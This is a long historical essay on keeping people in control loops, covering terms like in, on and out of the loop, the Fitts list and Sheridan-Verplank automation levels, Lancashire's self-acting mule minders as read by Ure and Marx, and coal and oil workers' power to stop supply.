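# Keeping people between machines and action: the historical arguments, from the spinning mill to autonomous weapons

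## What a control loop is and where a person can stand in it

A human in the loop is a person whose act or consent lies between an automatic system and its effects. Whether there should be such a person, and what that person should be able to do, is a question for engineering, labour relations, law and military ethics. British cotton masters and spinners argued over it in the 1830s, long before the phrase existed, and the same dispute has since arisen over coal, machine tools, aircraft, nuclear warning systems, conversational computer programs, bail decisions and weapons. The parties have seldom wanted the same thing. Some wanted a person there to catch the machine's mistakes or to answer for them, and many had wages or profits at stake.

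The loop in the phrase is a control loop, a cycle in which a system senses a state, compares it with a goal, acts, and senses the result. The textbook case is the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines from 1788. The engine has to turn at a steady speed although its load keeps changing. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a shaft that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and the arms pull a linkage that partly closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again. The goal is the speed at which the engine settles, which somebody chose beforehand by adjusting the weights and the linkage.

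A person can stand in several places around this machine. A stoker shovels coal, so he supplies the power but never touches the valve. If the governor is missing, a boy can sense the speed by watching a dial and calling out the reading, and an engineman can decide from the reading whether to open or close the valve. If the governor works out the correction but a catch holds the valve until the engineman lifts it, his role is to approve. If the catch is removed and he sits beside an emergency stop, his role is to watch. A fitter repairs the linkage when it snaps and may not see the engine for months.

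If the stoker goes home, the fire dies and the engine stops. Without the boy or the engineman, the valve stays where it was and the speed drifts with the load. If nobody lifts the catch, the valve does not move. But if the man on the stool leaves, the engine runs exactly as before, and without the fitter it runs until something breaks.

### In, on and out of the loop

The modern terms are based on that difference. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person does something. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can stop it in time.

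Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the first two positions by their causal role. A person in the loop is a gate, because no decision is made without their contribution, while a person on the loop is a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. On their account, a compulsory signature is a gate however routine the signing has become. They also point out that a person's position depends on which process is being considered. In their example, a car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, so the driver is in the loop for the lane change. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, which puts the driver on the loop for the route. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could intervene, so the most a person can do is adjust the sensitivity beforehand, much as somebody once set the weights on the governor.

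Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced them by hand through the Internet Archive and Google Scholar and found about ten meanings for "in the loop" alone. One comes from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which in 2019 defined it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Baum and Laux would call that "on the loop", because the person can intervene but doesn't have to. Two organisations can therefore both promise a human in the loop when one system stops if the person does nothing and the other carries on.

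"Human in the loop" now stands for a safeguard, but the phrase first described a person as a component of a control system, one whose role its users hoped to reduce. Anderson and Fort think that engineers were already speaking of things being "in the loop" in the 1940s. The earliest printed "human in the loop" they could find is in a Naval Research Laboratory report of 1958, and the early uses mostly concerned aiming missiles. The idea behind the phrase appears in a 1954 paper by two of the laboratory's researchers, Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor, who complained that people adapt. A human operator will make the best of a badly designed control, which helps the designer, but it also means that an equation describing the operator in one machine fails in the next. They concluded that the operator's task should be as simple as possible, ideally no more complex than what an amplifier does,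 and that mechanical parts should replace people wherever feasible. They knew that a person might also have to monitor a machine for safety, but they treated that as a separate matter.

"Out of the loop" was in print by 1963, when Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases of his trade. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is from 2000, in a paper on touch devices for exploring museum objects, where it had nothing to do with supervision. By 2011 an author was using it for a person who monitors the planning of drone missions. The military may well have used both phrases in speech before they appeared in print.

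Psychologists prefer a second sense of "out of the loop", which describes a person who is nominally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. A supervisor who is on the loop can therefore still be out of it if their attention lapses. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) uses the term in this sense and explores intermediate degrees of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

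### Dividing the work: Fitts, Sheridan and Verplank

If a person is to have some place in the system, somebody has to choose the place. The first well-known attempt at a general rule came from American air traffic control. In the summer of 1950 ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began planning research for the country's future air navigation system, and the result was Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. It contains a list of eleven statements about who does what better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. In slightly shortened form:

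| People surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
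| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list, which, read literally, is an instruction to automate whatever stands on the right and give people the rest. They warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and they knew that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. The warning was a good one, since long-term storage of information, which the list gives to people, is hardly a human speciality now.

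Critics have also questioned the comparison itself. Nehemiah Jordan accepted in 1963 that the facts in the list were correct, but he objected that if designers can compare a person with a machine, they can replace the person with one, so the method leads them to remove people altogether. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths, because new automation changes the work and creates new human strengths and weaknesses. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which tasks engineers have automated, mainly those that machines do better, but not as a guide to what engineers should do next. The list does seem to hold up as an explanation, but it gives no reason to keep a person in a task once a machine has become better at it.

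In the foreword to the 1951 volume, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the project, expected readers to dispute the view that people are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should do most of the monitoring. He thought experiments could settle the question. Meanwhile, automation kept creating jobs in which people monitor machines. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Cars have since brought the same job to people with no training for it. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) cites a review which suggests that drivers with more automation are more likely to do other things at the wheel, and so lose awareness of the road.

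The second scheme came from the seabed. Divers were reaching the depths at which the work became too dangerous, many underwater jobs were different every time, and nobody could yet build a robot to do them unaided. The practical answer was a remote-controlled vehicle with a computer that could manage short stretches of work by itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might share the control of such vehicles, and their report became famous for a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 10 the computer does everything and may leave the person uninformed. The middle of the scale has drawn most of the argument since:

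- At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level 6 it picks an action and gives the person a limited time to veto it before going ahead.
- At level 7 it acts, and then has to tell the person what it did.

The scale improves on the Fitts list by allowing a person and a machine to share a task. Later versions gave separate levels to separate stages of the work, so that a system might collect information automatically and leave the decision to a person. Baum and Laux object that the numbering makes the step from level 5 to level 6 look like any other, even though an operator's silence prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

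### How time limits the role

None of these schemes sets how long the person has to decide. A reviewer who must approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, even with no breaks or interruptions. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can properly read only 40 cases a day. The employer can then hire four more reviewers, or accept 160 approvals that rest on a glance or on trust in the machine.

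In general, if a reviewer's working day has *T* minutes and brings *n* cases, and a sound judgement takes *m* minutes, the share of cases that can get one is *T*/(*nm*), up to a maximum of 1. Once the reviewer has no spare time, doubling the caseload halves that share, whatever the reviewer's title or legal powers.

A person on the loop has even less time. Someone who supervises ten machines, each of which acts once a minute, has six seconds for each action, and must spend part of that noticing that something is wrong. Nobody could usefully approve every small movement of the governor's valve. Arithmetic can rule out some arrangements in advance, but we need evidence to know what reviewers achieve in practice, for instance in benefit and bail decisions.

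### Four reasons to keep a person, and the reasons people stayed

There are four basic arguments for keeping a person in the control loop. The argument from competence is that the person notices or handles what the machine cannot. The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be able to answer for the outcome. The argument from dignity is that those affected are owed a decision by another human being, even if a machine would have reached the same one. The argument from refusal is that those who give the orders should depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

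Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the first two arguments, competence and responsibility, in a modern form. He illustrates competence with a credit-scoring program that rejects an adult because someone mistyped his age, an error caught by a clerk who sees the applicant's photograph. On responsibility, Rahwan argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, and that there is no obvious substitute until someone finds a way to punish algorithms. He adds that one operator is enough when everybody agrees on the goal, such as landing an aircraft safely, but cannot settle a conflict between groups who want different things from the system.

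The four arguments require different arrangements. Competence requires time and information, so the reviewer with 2.4 minutes may fail that test entirely. The same reviewer can satisfy a crude version of responsibility by putting a name on the form, though it seems unjust to blame someone for a case that nobody could have read. Dignity seems to require a gate, since a person who merely lets a machine's decision pass has not clearly made one. Refusal also works best from a gate, or from the position of the stoker, who decides nothing but whose engine stops when he walks out. The man beside the emergency stop has to act to halt the machine, and it keeps running if he goes on strike. A better machine weakens the argument from competence but not the one from dignity. "Meaningful human control", a standard proposed for autonomous weapons, is an attempt to require more than a person's presence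 in the right position.

All four are reasons why people ought to stay, which is a separate question from why they did. The stoker kept his place as long as a man with a shovel was cheaper than a mechanical stoker. The operators of undersea vehicles stayed because no robot could do the job. Elsewhere the explanation may be a strong union, a statute, a manager's caution or habit. None of these shows that keeping a person was right, and even where there was a good argument for it, people may not have acted on that argument. The two questions are harder to separate when people stand to gain, because they usually offer the most respectable argument available. That is a reason to check the argument against what they did, but not to dismiss it. What a mill owner says about the yarn may still be true even if he wants to be rid of his spinners.

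## The self-acting mule and the workers who minded it

The spinning mule, which Samuel Crompton invented in the 1770s, turns cotton fibre into thread. For about fifty years it took a skilled spinner, usually a man, to work one. Many mill owners wanted to be rid of their spinners, and around 1830 they could buy an automatic mule that seemed to make this possible. Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, had patented it in 1825 and took out a second patent in 1830. People called it the self-acting mule, or self-actor, and employers expected it to let them replace the men with boys. But in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton trade, men went on running mules for more than a century.

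### What the spinner did, and what Roberts's machine took over

A mule makes thread in batches. A fixed frame holds bobbins of roving, a soft rope of cotton fibres with hardly any twist in it, and rollers feed the roving forward. Facing the rollers is a long carriage on wheels, which carries a row of spindles. The carriage rolls out about five feet while a length of thread forms between the rollers and each spindle. Then it rolls back while the spindles wind the thread up. On a hand-worked mule the cycle had four parts:

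1. Draw. The carriage moved away from the rollers slightly faster than the roving came out of them, which stretched the fibres thinner. In the factories, water or steam power came to help with this part.
2. Twist. The spindles turned as the carriage moved, and the twist bound the fibres into thread. Thin places took the twist first and became firm, so the thick places, still soft, went on stretching until they matched the rest.
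3. Back off. At the end of the run a few coils of thread were left around the bare top of each spindle. The spinner turned the spindles backwards just far enough to unwind them, and lowered a long wire called the faller across all the threads to guide them.
4. Wind on. The spinner pushed the carriage home, turning the spindles with one hand and working the faller with the other, so that the thread built up in even layers. The finished package, shaped like a cone, is a cop.

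Winding on was the hardest part to mechanise because the thread was wound along a cone, which is wider at one end than at the other. Five feet of thread goes round the cop about 19 times where it is an inch across, and about 76 times where it is a quarter of an inch across. The spindles therefore had to change speed as the faller moved the thread along the cone, and the pattern of speeds had to change as the cop grew. If the spindles ran too fast, the threads snapped, and if they ran too slowly, the threads went slack and curled into snarls. A misjudgement affected every thread on the carriage. The spinner closed this control loop himself by watching and feeling the threads and correcting the speed of his hand.

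Roberts mechanized the work that the spinner had done by hand. A reversing mechanism did the backing off. As the carriage ran in, a sloping guide called the shaper used a set of levers to move the faller, so the slope of the guide fixed the shape of the cop. A second wire under the threads rose to take up the slack. The moving carriage turned a drum through weighted ropes, and the drum drove the spindles at varying speeds.

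Unlike Watt's governor, the shaper and the cams repeated a movement somebody had set beforehand, regardless of what was happening to the cotton. The self-actor also could not detect a broken thread. This limitation mattered more as mules got bigger. Crompton's first mule had 48 spindles, and by 1890 a large one had 1,320 on a carriage up to 150 feet long. At four draws a minute, such a mule spun five miles of thread every minute. On the slightly smaller mules of the 1920s, five or six threads broke each minute.

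One man, the minder, ran a pair of these machines with two assistants, the big (or side) piecer and the little piecer. The piecers had 15 to 20 seconds to find and mend each broken thread while the carriage moved. The team also replaced empty bobbins and took off the full cops. The minder adjusted the mules and started each new set of cops by stopping the carriage and taking it in slowly while he worked the faller himself.

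The self-acting mule still needed people to clean it. The minder stopped the mule and raised his hands above his head before the piecers went in. They had to run bent double under the threads, along the whole length of the carriage, to wipe away loose fibre. When they had finished, they ran to agreed places where he could see them both. The minder was on the loop during an ordinary draw, since the carriage moved whether or not he did anything, but he was in the loop for the restart after cleaning, when a child could be killed if he didn't look first.

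### Ure's case against the skilled spinner

Andrew Ure made the employers' case with unusual frankness in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835). Ure, a Glasgow professor, had spent several months touring the cotton districts, where mill owners showed him round, and he admired almost everything he saw. He argued that skilled labour was usually the most expensive part of production under the old handicraft system. A factory owner could break a process into parts, give each part to a machine, and then hire less skilled, cheaper workers.

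Ure objected to the temperament of skilled workmen as well as their cost. The more skilful a workman is, he wrote, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tends to become, and one irregular worker can damage a whole system of connected machines. Ure therefore wanted employers to reduce the job to watchfulness and quick fingers, which young people soon learn. In time, he expected "mere overlookers of machines" to replace skilled labour altogether. He reverses the argument from competence by treating the skilled person as the source of the errors. His complaint also lends some support to the argument from refusal, because a skilled man can be self-willed when his employer cannot easily do without him.

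Ure predicted that the self-actor would lead mill owners to discharge most of the men and keep the adolescents and children. His evidence came from a factory owner near Stockport, who told a government commission that he would save £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty male spinners at about 25 shillings each. Forty men's wages at that rate come to £50, so the estimate leaves out the cost of the machines and of anybody hired to take over the men's remaining duties. Ure treated this projection by an interested party as if it were a result.

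Ure also believed that machines were good for workers because they spared them exhausting adjustments and painful repetition. He compared the factory weaver, who had almost nothing to do and a steady wage, with the hand weaver in his damp hovel. His best example is slubbing, a stage between carding wool and spinning it. The slubber worked by hand, and children fed his machine. If he was sober, the work went steadily, but if he drank and had a temper, he could terrorise the children, whatever the owner's rules were. This is a serious point that does not depend on profits. People who stand between a machine and its effects may have power over others as well as over the machine, and some will abuse it.

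The same book traces the invention to strikes. On this account, factory owners around Hyde and Stalybridge, near Manchester, feared that repeated stoppages would drive their trade abroad, so they asked the engineering firm in which Roberts was a partner for a mule that could work without spinners. That probably explains why Roberts took up the problem when he did, and why he could expect customers. But it cannot fully explain the machine, because engineers would have had reason to mechanise the winding even if the spinners had never gone on strike. Mule builders were already discussing an automatic version in the 1790s, and in 1818 William Eaton devised a way of backing off that used two faller wires.

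### The minders who stayed

The self-actor spread first in coarse spinning. Hand-worked mules survived in fine spinning into the 1890s because fine thread needed gentler handling. Even where the self-actor took over completely, a grown man usually remained in charge of each pair of mules. A typical mill of 1890 had more than 60 mules, which means about 30 minders and 60 piecers for nearly 80,000 spindles. Mills did need very few men for each pound of yarn, as Ure had predicted, but the men kept the post he expected them to lose.

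The minder was a wage earner with employees of his own, an odd position by modern standards. His employer paid him by the piece for what the two mules produced, and out of this he paid the piecers, whom he had hired himself. He earned much more than they did. *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick 1981) compares the average hourly earnings of mule spinners in Massachusetts with those in Oldham, a centre of coarse spinning. In 1891 the Americans earned 32 per cent more than an Oldham minder and 174 per cent more than a big piecer, so the minder's hourly pay was about 2.1 times the big piecer's. The figures for 1897 give almost the same ratio.

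Minders organised early. By 1845, fifteen years after Roberts's second patent, a union of Lancashire and Yorkshire spinners had "Self Acting Minders" in its title. It faded after a slump, and in 1870 a lasting federation, known in the trade as the Amalgamation, took its place. By the late 1880s about 90 per cent of cotton spinners belonged to it. It had some 18,000 members at the turn of the century and 22,000 by 1910, when nearly every male mule spinner had joined. (A figure of 50,349 for 1907 presumably counts piecers too.) High dues paid for a large strike fund. Members were nicknamed "barefoot aristocrats" because they worked barefoot in hot, damp rooms but were well paid and controlled who could do the job.

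In 1885, employers in south-east Lancashire demanded a 10 per cent wage cut, and the union settled for 5 per cent. But the minders did achieve a stable system of piece rates, which Huberman (1995) set out to explain in *When Piece Rates Work*. Printed lists fixed a price for each grade of yarn, with allowances for the size of the mule and the speed of production. Together, the Bolton list for fine spinning and the Oldham list for coarse spinning determined the earnings of 75 per cent of Lancashire's spinners. Wages moved 5 or 10 per cent above or below the standard as trade rose and fell, but the lists stayed in place. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the leading historians of British trade unions, admitted that some of the lists' principles still perplexed them after prolonged study.

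Employers kept to the lists even though they were tempted to cut the rate when a spinner on piece rates earned more by working harder or learning to run the machine better. Huberman describes the problem as a game. The employer does best if the spinner gives full effort and the rate then falls, less well if the rate holds, and worst if the spinner holds back. The spinner does best with full effort at a steady rate and worst if he gives full effort and then suffers a cut. In a single round, a spinner who can predict what the employer will do holds back, and both end up worse off than they would with full effort at a steady rate. If they expect to deal with each other for years, they can do better, because the employer leaves the rate alone as long as the spinner works, and the spinner slows down if the employer cuts it.

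Early factory masters cut rates, and spinners held back effort. Conditions changed around the middle of the century, when workers began to move less often. Bolton and Oldham also specialised in different yarns, and in a compact district each side could see whether the other was keeping to agreements. Fall River, Massachusetts, also used self-actors, and many of its first mule spinners came from Lancashire and tried to defend standard rates in their new town. But American workers changed towns and trades more often, employers kept cutting rates, and the local wage lists never had the same force as Lancashire's. On Huberman's account, the machine did not determine how the gains from using it were shared.

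### Supervision, bargaining or skill?

Historians disagree about why the men kept the post. Lazonick argued in 1979 that the self-actor had made the work easier, and that adult men remained as minders because of their supervisory role and bargaining power. The minder recruited the piecers, taught them and kept them working, so an employer who got rid of him would have needed a foreman instead. Once the minders had a strong union, removing them would also have meant a costly fight.

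Mary Freifeld replied in 1986 that the self-acting mule was less automatic than its name implied. She argued that it had changed the spinner's skills without eliminating them, and that mills kept experienced men because inexperienced people could not have run the mules properly.

The work itself provides a good deal of evidence for her view. Minders adjusted their mules so much that no two ran in quite the same way. Fine yarns needed manual correction while the top of the cop was forming, and a badly started cop could spoil what followed. Piece rates gave the minder a reason to care about all this. In a report for 1888 that Lazonick quotes, the spinners' union observed that most of its disputes had once been about old machinery but were now about "bad work", the trade's term for material that broke too often. The minders, who lost money when the cotton was poor, could detect the problem when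 the self-actor could not.

But skill does not easily explain the minder's privileges. Big piecers spent years beside the same machines, and many must have known how to run them long before a post fell vacant. If competence alone had decided the matter, an employer could have put two of them in joint charge of a pair of mules and divided the pay more evenly. Lazonick reports that both employers and piecers tried to undermine the minder's position and failed. A purely technical explanation does not easily account for that failure, especially since the minder earned twice as much as the piecer. This evidence is not quite decisive, because some of the difference in pay may have reflected real differences in ability.

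Comparing Lancashire with Fall River helps to separate the two explanations. Fall River's mule spinners were also mostly men, and they earned more than Lancashire's minders, though they had weaker lists and less secure rates. Mills therefore seem to have needed experienced spinners wherever they used self-actors, as Freifeld would expect, but the spinners' control over the terms of the job depended on the union, the district and how easily either side could leave. Huberman gives a further reason to combine the explanations. He finds that from about 1850 workers' own efforts contributed significantly to the growth in output, so an employer had something to lose by driving out people who were still getting better at running his particular mules.

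Neither explanation accounts for why the minder was a man. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) traces that to the period before the factories. Spinning had traditionally been women's work. The records of Samuel Oldknow, a cotton manufacturer who adopted the mule early, show that by 1792 men earned more on it because they had the strength to push the larger machines, which made the finest and best-paid yarn more easily. The records give no sign that he paid women less for the same output. The self-actor then removed most of the pushing. Women could also tend spinning machinery, since Ure mentions mills full of throstles, an older type that spun continuously, where women and girls over sixteen did all the spinning. By the 1830s, however, the men had the experience and the unions, and boys learned the trade by working for them, so the job stayed with men long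 after strength had stopped mattering.

Employers finally removed the mule spinner by replacing the mule with the ring frame, which did not need him. A ring frame draws, twists and winds in one continuous action, so it has no carriage to bring home and no winding stroke to adjust, and women usually ran it. New England adopted it much faster than Lancashire. Lazonick calculates that savings on labour explain very little of the difference, and he gives more weight to the cost of the raw cotton that each machine needed. Huberman adds that the wage lists made it hard to switch, because a mill that adopted ring spinning had to reorganise the work and relearn its methods of pay. From the 1950s improved ring frames displaced the mule in Britain, while foreign competition shrank the whole industry and an Act of 1959 encouraged mills to scrap old machinery. The Amalgamation had 3,262 members left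 in 1965 and decided to dissolve in 1970, about 140 years after Roberts's second patent.

### Marx reads Ure

Karl Marx took much of his picture of the automatic factory from Ure, whose politics he detested. He first used it in the notebooks now known as the *Grundrisse*, which he wrote in 1857 and 1858 to clarify his own ideas. A few pages have become famous as the "Fragment on Machines", but Victorian readers never saw them. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* recounts that a Moscow edition of the notebooks appeared in 1939 and a complete English translation only in 1973, and that the fragment's name comes from an Italian journal that printed the pages in 1964. Since then people have applied the fragment to assembly-line robots, office computers and the internet.

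In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx argues that automatic machinery takes over the worker's skill and strength. A craftsman's tool carries his activity to the material, and the result depends on his skill. In an automatic system, the worker's activity "merely transmits the machine's work" to the material; he supervises the machine and guards against interruptions. The knowledge built into the machine belongs to science rather than to the worker, who experiences it as somebody else's power. This is an early, bleak account of what later writers, above all Harry Braverman, discussed as deskilling.

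A few pages later, Marx treats the same development as an opportunity. As industry comes to depend on science, he writes, the human being stands beside the production process as its "watchman and regulator". Direct labour contributes less and less to wealth, so hours worked are no longer a sensible measure of it. Society could then reduce necessary work to a minimum and leave everyone time to develop their abilities in art and science. He describes self-acting mules, railways and telegraphs as organs of the human brain made by human hands.

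The two passages are compatible because machinery's effect on workers depends on who owns it. Marx argues that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital. As long as it is capital, its owner uses the time it saves to get more surplus labour, so the most advanced machines can leave people working longer than they did with simple tools. Workers would be free only when they controlled that surplus labour themselves. The watchman's post is therefore a technical precondition for a better life, but Marx does not claim that it is enough to create one.

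In *Capital*, published in 1867, Marx went back to Ure's book and found two descriptions of the factory. In one, many kinds of workers cooperate to tend a system of machines with skill. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton made up of mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a moving force that regulates itself. Ure offered both as definitions of the same thing, but Marx objected that they differ over who is in command. In the first, the workers are in charge and the machinery is their instrument, while in the second, the automaton is in charge and the workers are its conscious parts. He thought the first could apply to any large-scale use of machines and the second described their use under capitalism. He also put the self-actor at the head of the inventions since 1830 that had given employers weapons against revolts.

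*On the origins of Marx's general intellect* also points out that in *Capital* Marx dropped the suggestion that accumulated knowledge would make labour secondary and so bring the system down, and that he built on the mathematician Charles Babbage's idea that a new machine copies an existing division of labour. Roberts's mule fits this idea well. Its drum does the work of one of the spinner's hands and its shaper does the work of the other. But Roberts reproduced the spinner's movements and left most of the noticing to the minder and his piecers, and it remained a large part of their work.

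The first passage of the *Fragment* describes the piecers well but the minder less well. The carriage set the piecers' pace, and guarding against interruptions is a fair summary of mending ten or more broken threads a minute on a pair of mules. The minder, however, tuned the machines and chose his staff, and his judgement affected both the yarn and his income. Marx wrote as if skill had passed entirely to the machine, which is what Ure had promised the mill owners, though by then minders had been naming themselves in the titles of their unions for more than a decade.

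The minder was about as close to Marx's "watchman and regulator" as a Victorian worker could get, but he had little leisure, since the mules ran 56 hours a week around 1890. His history therefore supports Marx's claim that supervising a machine frees nobody as long as its owner decides what happens to the time saved. It cannot test Marx's prediction about what would follow if the workers decided.

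In a less famous remark in the *Fragment*, Marx observes that the more an owner has invested in machinery, the more every interruption costs him, because idle machines lose their usefulness without passing any value on to a product. This explains the minders' power better than either of the well-known passages. A minder who walked out in 1890 stopped 2,640 spindles, compared with 48 on Crompton's first mule, and the Amalgamation could stop whole towns. Ure had expected automation to make the worker easier to replace, but it also made his absence more expensive, and a union that controlled the supply of replacements could take advantage of that.

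Both descriptions Marx found in Ure's book were partly true of the same pair of mules. The carriage set the pace of work, but the minder commanded two people and had a union that could bargain over the terms on which the carriage ran. *Capital* distinguishes the operatives who work at machines from the assistants who feed them, but Marx contrasts the automaton with the workers as a whole, and the workers in the spinning room were divided. The minder profited from his piecers' effort, and his union generally kept out less skilled workers. A piecer would probably have seen the minder, more than the machine, as the one in command.

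## Coal miners, oil and the power to stop supply

A strike by mule minders could stop a town's mills, but by the end of the nineteenth century coal miners could threaten to stop a whole country, because its trains, factories and power stations ran on coal. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell thinks that this threat helped to create mass democracy in Europe and North America, and that companies and governments later escaped it by turning to oil. He first made this case, an ambitious historical version of the argument from refusal, in the article *Carbon democracy* (2009), and expanded it into a book of the same title in 2011.

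### From the coalface to the ballot

Mitchell starts with geography. Wood, crops, wind and water supplied energy thinly over wide areas, so no small group of workers could cut it off. Coal came from a few districts, such as South Wales, the Ruhr and Appalachia, and it held enough energy to be worth moving a long way. By the 1840s, Britain would have needed forests covering twice its area to get as much energy from timber as it got from coal. The coal travelled along a few narrow routes, from the pit to the railway and then to a port, a factory or a power station. At every stage, workers had to cut, load, haul or shovel it.

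Managers also found it hard to supervise work underground. In the room-and-pillar method, two miners had a chamber to themselves and left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. They usually decided where to cut and how much to leave. Carter Goodrich, who described this "miner's freedom" in 1925, thought it was the opposite of feeding a machine in a modern factory. Miners often struck to defend this freedom against mechanisation, or to resist longer hours and more dangerous methods. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries.

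Independence helps to explain why miners were willing to strike, but their strikes mattered because so many other people needed the coal. Stoppages commonly spread to the railways, the docks and shipping. In 1873 Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike, arguing that workers organised well enough to carry one out would already be strong enough to overthrow the state. After the Russian strikes of 1905, Rosa Luxemburg argued that separate local disputes could merge into a revolution without a unified movement to direct them. Mitchell agrees that they could merge, but attributes this more to the railways and canals that physically linked the strikers.

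The last step in the argument is that owners and politicians who feared strikes had a reason to accept welfare programmes and universal suffrage. Mitchell thinks they hoped these reforms would calm the workers. Mackenzie King, whom Rockefeller hired after the 1914 massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, warned that closing the mines and railways would paralyse a nation "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". King later became prime minister of Canada and the architect of its welfare state.

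In 1889 two waves of coal strikes shocked the new German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labour reforms. In March 1890 he convened an international conference on working standards in coal mines. On the day it opened, the miners of England and Wales began a strike that, according to the *New York Times*, brought out 260,000 men, women and children. The British strike of 1912 had a more direct result. About a million miners stopped work at the beginning of March to demand a minimum wage, and before the end of the month Parliament passed an act establishing one, though it left the amounts to district boards.

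These cases support the link between strikes and better conditions, but not between strikes and the vote. German men could already vote in national elections in 1889, and Britain extended the vote to all men in 1918, after a war in which the government had needed soldiers as well as coal. Strikers could also disrupt the whole supply chain and still lose. Union leaders called off the British General Strike of 1926 after nine days, and the miners, who stayed out for months, went back on worse terms.

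### Why oil was harder to stop

Oil companies needed fewer workers than coal companies to produce the same amount of energy, because underground pressure pushes oil up the well. Their workers stayed on the surface, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that trains did for coal. Liquid fuel flowed into a ship's furnace by itself, so oil-burning ships didn't need stokers, who could go on strike.

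Oil was also easier to send across oceans. Producers exported 60 to 80 per cent of it from the 1920s onwards, compared with about 15 per cent of coal. Tankers often left port without a final destination, and their owners could redirect them if a strike closed one source. Mitchell compares coal routes to a tree, with branches at each end and a single trunk that strikers could block. Oil routes were more like an electrical grid, in which supply can take another path.

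A strike takes longer to exhaust a country's fuel if the country can get more from elsewhere. If it has *S* tonnes in stock, burns *D* tonnes a day and can still get *A* tonnes a day from elsewhere, it runs out after *S*/(*D* − *A*) days. A country that has 3,000 tonnes in stock and burns 100 tonnes a day runs out in 30 days if the stoppage is complete. If tankers bring in 60 tonnes a day, the strikers must hold out for 75 days, and if they bring in 100, the stock never runs out.

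Some politicians saw this advantage at the time. Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), which summarises part of Mitchell's book, recounts that the Royal Navy relied on high-quality coal from South Wales, where miners were striking when Winston Churchill took charge of the fleet. After the strikes of 1911–12, Churchill called the policy of the general strike "a factor which must be dealt with", and he moved the Navy to oil. He also wanted oil because it made warships faster and easier to refuel. After the Second World War, American planners used scarce steel and Marshall Plan funds to bring Middle Eastern oil to Europe. Mitchell reports that they justified this partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners.

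### Oil workers who did stop supply

Mitchell's article also describes oil workers who found points where they could stop the flow but were defeated by armed force or replacement workers. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided into two branches. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. They then set out to march 250 kilometres to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah. In 1936 the British had broken a strike at Haifa by using Royal Navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery.

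Iran is a much harder case for Mitchell's argument. In late September 1978, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to stay in power for another ten years, yet the monarchy fell the following February. The historian Peyman Jafari argues that a series of oil strikes contributed greatly to its fall. Jafari reports in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* that the industry employed 2.3 per cent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors' staff. That is about 80,000 to 160,000 people, who normally produced five to six million barrels a day.

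The strikes began at the Tehran refinery on 8 September and spread to other refineries and the southern oilfields. They subsided when officials made concessions, but in October workers at the Abadan refinery staged a sit-in, and a second wave followed. By the end of the month, the strikers were demanding an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, and by December they wanted the shah to go. Soldiers forced some strikers to work at bayonet point. When officials threatened to dismiss them, more than 6,000 resigned.

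By early January 1979, strikes had cut Iran's oil output to roughly a twentieth of its normal level, just over a quarter of the 960,000 or so barrels a day the country needed for its own use. The state lost export revenue, and both the ministries and the army ran short of fuel. The strikes had taken months to become this effective, partly because a sudden stoppage can damage a refinery and a safe shutdown takes a long time, as Jafari (2018) notes in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*. Many refinery workers kept turning up and worked slowly before they stopped, and those in the process departments were the last to join.

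Mitchell wrote that the oil installations of the Middle East did not give workers the same power to "paralyse energy systems and build a more democratic order". Iranian oil workers did paralyse the system, so the first half of that claim is too strong. His point about tankers still holds, because it concerns the countries that buy oil. A European government could look for oil elsewhere, but the shah had no similar way to replace his export revenue.

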